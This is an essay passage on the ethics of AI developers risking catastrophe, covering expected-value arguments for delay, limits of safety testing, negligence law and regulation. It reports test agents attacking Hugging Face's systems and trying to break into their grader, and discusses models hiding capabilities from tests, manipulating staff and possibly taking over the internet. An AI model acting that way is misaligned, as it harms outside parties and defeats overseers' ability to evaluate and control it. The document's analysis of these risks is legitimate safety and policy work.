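To include this consideration in Häggström's taxi story, suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack, and reaching hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. Jumping the bridge has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, an expected loss of 0.04 lives, but it has an expected gain of 0.1 lives. A passenger might now sensibly tell the driver to jump. The two passengers who aren't ill could still object, because they would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit.

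Suppose delaying AI by a year would lead to 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.25 percentage points. If that chance were 5%, the delay would have to bring it below 4.75%. If it were 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

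Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, which makes it difficult to use this defence against a slowdown. He does not seem to disagree, since he now argues for slowing down. The defence works better against a ban lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues would accept if safety required it.

The lives lost on each side may also differ morally. Thomson denied that saving five people could justify seriously and permanently disabling one person. Someone who agrees with her will want a ratio of lives saved to lives lost much better than one to one before letting a company endanger people without their consent.

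If the cures arrive, patients will have every reason to be glad that the developers hurried, like Nora, who reached her dying father in time because the shipowner didn't wait for an inspection. They will also say that the developers were right to hurry. But the developers could foresee the cures, so a fair assessment of their decision already includes this benefit, weighted by how likely it was. Counting it again because the cures arrived would make the original risk look better than it was.

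### The defence that the precautions are reasonable

Amodei's main reply to the dice comparison is that careful work can change the odds. He says the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Häggström thinks that the companies' safety tests can't support this confidence, for three reasons:

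- Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release.
- A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, so testers need to know that the model is honest before they can trust the result.
- Staff have to run a model inside the company in order to test it. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, it could manipulate them.

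The second reason is the most serious, although Häggström overstates it in saying that it makes testing strictly useless. Teachers know that pupils cheat, but they still learn something from exams by watching the room and comparing the answers with other work. Developers can similarly combine tests with evidence about what happens inside a model. Before anything goes wrong, outsiders can investigate whether developers do this well enough. This is the strongest argument for the embedded evaluators, who may be able to check what a company would otherwise only assert.

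Amodei says Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", citing occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These occasions are evidence that it will sometimes make sacrifices for caution, but much weaker evidence that its methods will control a far more powerful system. Häggström notes that no model has yet caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mainly because none has been capable enough to test the safety procedures fully.

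The best evidence that a particular test was adequate when a company relied on it is what the testers looked for, what they found and how they responded. If later models also cause no disaster, that will be evidence about those models, but it will not show that the test was adequate.

### When part of the risk comes true

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack outside targets. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

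The agents intruded on a company that had no part in the decision to run the test, so this was not a pure risk. If OpenAI took an unreasonable risk, Hugging Face has a complaint about the intrusion itself, in addition to any complaint others have about being endangered.

The incident is also a near miss. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People become more cautious after a near miss only if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, as Amodei does here.

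Lara got home safely by luck, because no child happened to step into the road. The agents, though, may have done little damage mainly because they weren't capable of more. If the testers had good reason to know this beforehand, it counts in their favour, but it won't help the next group of testers if their agents are more capable. The incident is worrying because of how the agents behaved, and a developer can learn from that behaviour regardless of how much damage it caused.

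The incidents also raise the standard for later decisions. A developer that trusted its test environment in June might have been careless or merely mistaken. By August, developers had much more reason to doubt that such environments were secure, so the same trust would have been harder to justify even if no agent escaped again. If nobody has lost control of the internet by September 2027, Amodei's warning will not have been false, because he said only that it could happen.

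### What law can do before a catastrophe

OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that "we can't just be reactive" when a technology might threaten humanity's existence, and compared AI in this respect with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. The law of negligence is reactive, because a person who was endangered but not harmed can't sue. This may not matter much for ordinary risks, since a company that expects to pay for any injuries has a reason to prevent them. But the threat of a lawsuit gives developers the least reason to be careful about the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and if everyone died there would be no court to make it pay.

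Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, has proposed using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens, while they can still be sued and have money to pay. Courts normally award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would also let courts award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, even if the developer showed no malice or recklessness.

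Suppose releasing a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay for, and a one in ten chance of causing a small incident of the same kind. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $100 million. If courts added $1 billion to the compensation whenever the small incident occurred, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million, the same as the expected damage from the catastrophe.

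This method resembles Lewis's penal lottery. Only developers who have an incident pay, but each developer's expected payment depends on the risk it took, so using the method doesn't require assuming that an unlucky developer behaved worse than a lucky one. But it has serious practical problems. A court would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages far greater than the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A developer whose dangerous model caused no incident would also pay nothing.

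Regulation can deal with that last case, because a company can breach a duty to take precautions even if no one is harmed. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that fails to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and to reduce serious risks from them.

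Amodei wants American law to go further. According to Mynavi News, he proposes compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or starts using it internally, and wants authorities to be able to stop training or release if the danger is unacceptable. He would also make companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He wants to keep ordinary liability, so a company that followed the rules but failed to take due care would still have to pay for the harm it caused. The first three proposals control risks when companies take them, while liability applies only after harm has occurred.

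### The verdicts

Suppose first that the risk was unjustified on the evidence and no catastrophe followed. On the prospective view, the developers acted wrongly. An objectivist will say they acted wrongly only if another course would have turned out better. That could easily be true, since a slower approach might have produced the same cures with fewer ruined careers and no attacks on outside systems. If people have a right against unreasonable danger, the developers also wronged the people they endangered, even those who are now grateful.

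If no catastrophe occurred, not all of the AI developers' critics would have been mistaken. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to extinction, so a good outcome with those methods would prove its title wrong. But Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because society demands strict precautions against far smaller dangers, such as those of nuclear power. Someone who put the chance at 10% would have little reason to withdraw that objection after one good outcome.

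Now suppose the risk was justified because the developers had good evidence that every alternative was worse. On the prospective view, they acted permissibly, and this would be true even if a catastrophe had followed. But this applies only to the decisions that the evidence supported. A company might be justified in building advanced AI and still act wrongly by ignoring a failed security test, just as the shipowner could have been right to run a shipping line but wrong to send out that ship without an inspection.

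If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to demand an apology, feel resentment or give evidence. The victims would still have been wronged if the risk was unreasonable, just as a murdered hermit is wronged even if nobody misses him. But anyone who looks back on the development of AI will live in a world where people survived it. Developers who ask to be judged only by results are therefore asking for a test that nobody could apply if the worst happened.

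| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe with survivors | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectivism** | Not wrong, unless another course would have turned out better | Wrong, unless every other course would have been at least as bad | Wrong, unless every other course would have been at least as bad |
| **Prospective view** | Wrong only if the risk was unjustified on the evidence | Wrong only if the risk was unjustified on the evidence | Wrong only if the risk was unjustified on the evidence |
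| **Belief-relative view** | Wrong only if the developers believed they had a better option | Wrong only if the developers believed they had a better option | Wrong only if the developers believed they had a better option |
| **Wronging, if people have a right against unreasonable danger** | If the risk was unreasonable, everyone exposed to it has a complaint | If the risk was unreasonable, the people harmed have a much graver complaint | If the risk was unreasonable, everyone was gravely wronged and nobody is left to complain |
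| **Blame, if outcomes don't affect it** | Depends on how reckless the developers were | The same as if no catastrophe had followed | The same as if no catastrophe had followed |
| **Blame, if outcomes add to existing fault** | Reckless developers deserve some blame | Equally reckless developers deserve more | Equally reckless developers deserve the most, but nobody is left to blame them |
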